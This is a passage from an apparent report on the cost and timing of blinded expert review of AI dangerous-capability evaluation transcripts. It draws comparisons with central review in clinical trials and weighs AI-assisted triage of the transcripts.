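The total depends little on how often the third expert is needed. In E2100, two central readers disagreed about 34% of patients, and at that rate the full review would take 585 hours. *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials* found that the need for a third reader varies widely with how disagreement is defined, and it treats a rate above 50% as a warning sign. Even at 50%, the review would take 625 hours and cost $93,750.

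Reading time matters much more. A model that works for several days can leave a record that takes an expert a full day to follow. The next table uses the same 20% rate of third readings and assumes a team of six experts who each read 25 hours a week.

| Time per transcript | All 500 transcripts | Calendar time | One-fifth sample | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 550 hours, $82,500 | 3.7 weeks | 110 hours, $16,500 | 4 working days |
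| 2 hours | 2,200 hours, $330,000 | 15 weeks | 440 hours, $66,000 | 3 weeks |
| 8 hours | 8,800 hours, $1.32 million | 59 weeks | 1,760 hours, $264,000 | 12 weeks |

Blinding could double these figures, because the experts also have to read transcripts from other models. If they read as many of those as they do from the evaluated model, the full review in the first row would take 1,100 hours, cost $165,000 and last more than seven weeks. The coordinator's work and a secure place to read would cost extra.

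Few release schedules allow that much time. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, too little even for the smallest blinded sample in the table. OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold and concluded 25 days later that it had. In that time, six experts could barely have read 500 short transcripts, with none from other models mixed in. They could have read a blinded sample of a fifth of those transcripts in a week and a half, but they couldn't have read even a fifth of the day-long transcripts in the 25 days.

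Hiring 12 experts instead of six would halve the calendar time, but few people are qualified to judge an attack on a hardened operating system, and some of them already work for AI developers. A developer could more easily save time by writing the rules, signing contracts, training the reviewers and collecting older models' transcripts before the new model is ready.

### Could AI systems do the first reading?

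An AI system can read 500 long transcripts quickly, but similar methods have had mixed results in medicine. In *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (2025), Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues from Eli Lilly and the University of Pittsburgh asked AI models to decide whether deaths in drug trials had cardiovascular causes. The first step extracted the relevant events from each patient's records. A model then considered the possible causes of death in turn, following the written rules that human committees use.

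GPT-4's verdict matched the human experts' on 68% of deaths, and Llama 3's matched on 65%. Of the information extracted from the records, 96% was correct, but the first step missed 29% of the relevant events. Another AI model rated the reasoning for 100 patients as logically consistent in 98% of cases but accurate about the timing of events in only 31%.

Those models are now far out of date, so the 68% is weak evidence of what current systems can do. The AI judge in BIABench agreed with a biologist on 87% of items in 2026. But missing evidence is still a problem, because if an AI system leaves the crucial command out of its summary of a transcript, an expert who reads only the summary can't correct the mistake.

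*AI in Clinical Development* (Duke Clinical Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts at a January 2026 meeting classed AI that directly affects trial endpoints as high-risk and wanted it rigorously validated before anyone relies on it. They also accepted that people can't check everything an AI system produces, and suggested sending cases to human reviewers based on the stakes and the system's uncertainty.

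An AI reader from a different developer could read all 500 transcripts and flag 60 as doubtful. Two experts would then read those 60 and a random 60 of the other 440, without seeing the AI reader's verdicts. At 30 minutes per reading, with a third reading for 20% of the transcripts, this would take 132 hours and cost $19,800, about a quarter of the price of a full review. If each reading took a working day, it would cost about $317,000, compared with $1.32 million for a full review. Mixing in other models' transcripts would double both figures, as before.

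The experts read the random 60 runs to estimate how often the AI reader is wrong. If they find no mistakes, the AI reader could still be wrong about as many as 5% of the 440, or roughly 20 runs. Those mistakes could move the model's score by up to four percentage points. With a threshold of 50%, that wouldn't matter for a score of 20%, but for a score of 48% the experts would need to read more runs.

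### When is review worth its price?

Full review is most useful when a few changed verdicts could move a model's score across a threshold. If the score is far from the threshold and a program graded the runs, experts can read only the flagged runs and a small random sample.

Blinded review is also worth paying for when grading depends on opinion and the original graders knew which cases were which. In the Roche trials studied by Lian and colleagues, central review made the drug's benefit look more than 15% weaker in 37% of open-label comparisons, compared with 18% of double-blind ones. Amit and colleagues consider central review unnecessary for many trials that are double-blind or find a large effect. They suggest reviewing a sample of cases in large trials without good blinding, and every case in smaller trials, where a few errors can change the result and full review costs less.

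Full blinded grading would add little to the cost of uplift trials that rely on expert grading. If two experts spent an hour on each of 120 written plans and a third expert read 20% of them, the grading would take 264 hours and cost $39,600, about 2% of the cost of Active Site's trial.

The price also looks small compared with the harm these tests are meant to prevent. Barrett and colleagues counted losses above $1 billion as severe harm. An $82,500 review would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 12,000 chance of preventing a loss of that size. The review may be much more likely than that to change a verdict, but most wrong verdicts wouldn't lead to a disaster, because an attacker would still have to find the model useful and get past its other safeguards. Delaying a release also has downsides, especially if the model could help people fix their software before someone attacks it.

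If a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, it could review a sample of the results before release and the rest afterwards. A developer that plans to let anyone download the model should finish the review before release. Blinded marking is hardest to justify when the developer has already accepted the more worrying conclusion. OpenAI treated Astra as having reached the Critical threshold, so paying experts to confirm its successes would probably have changed nothing.
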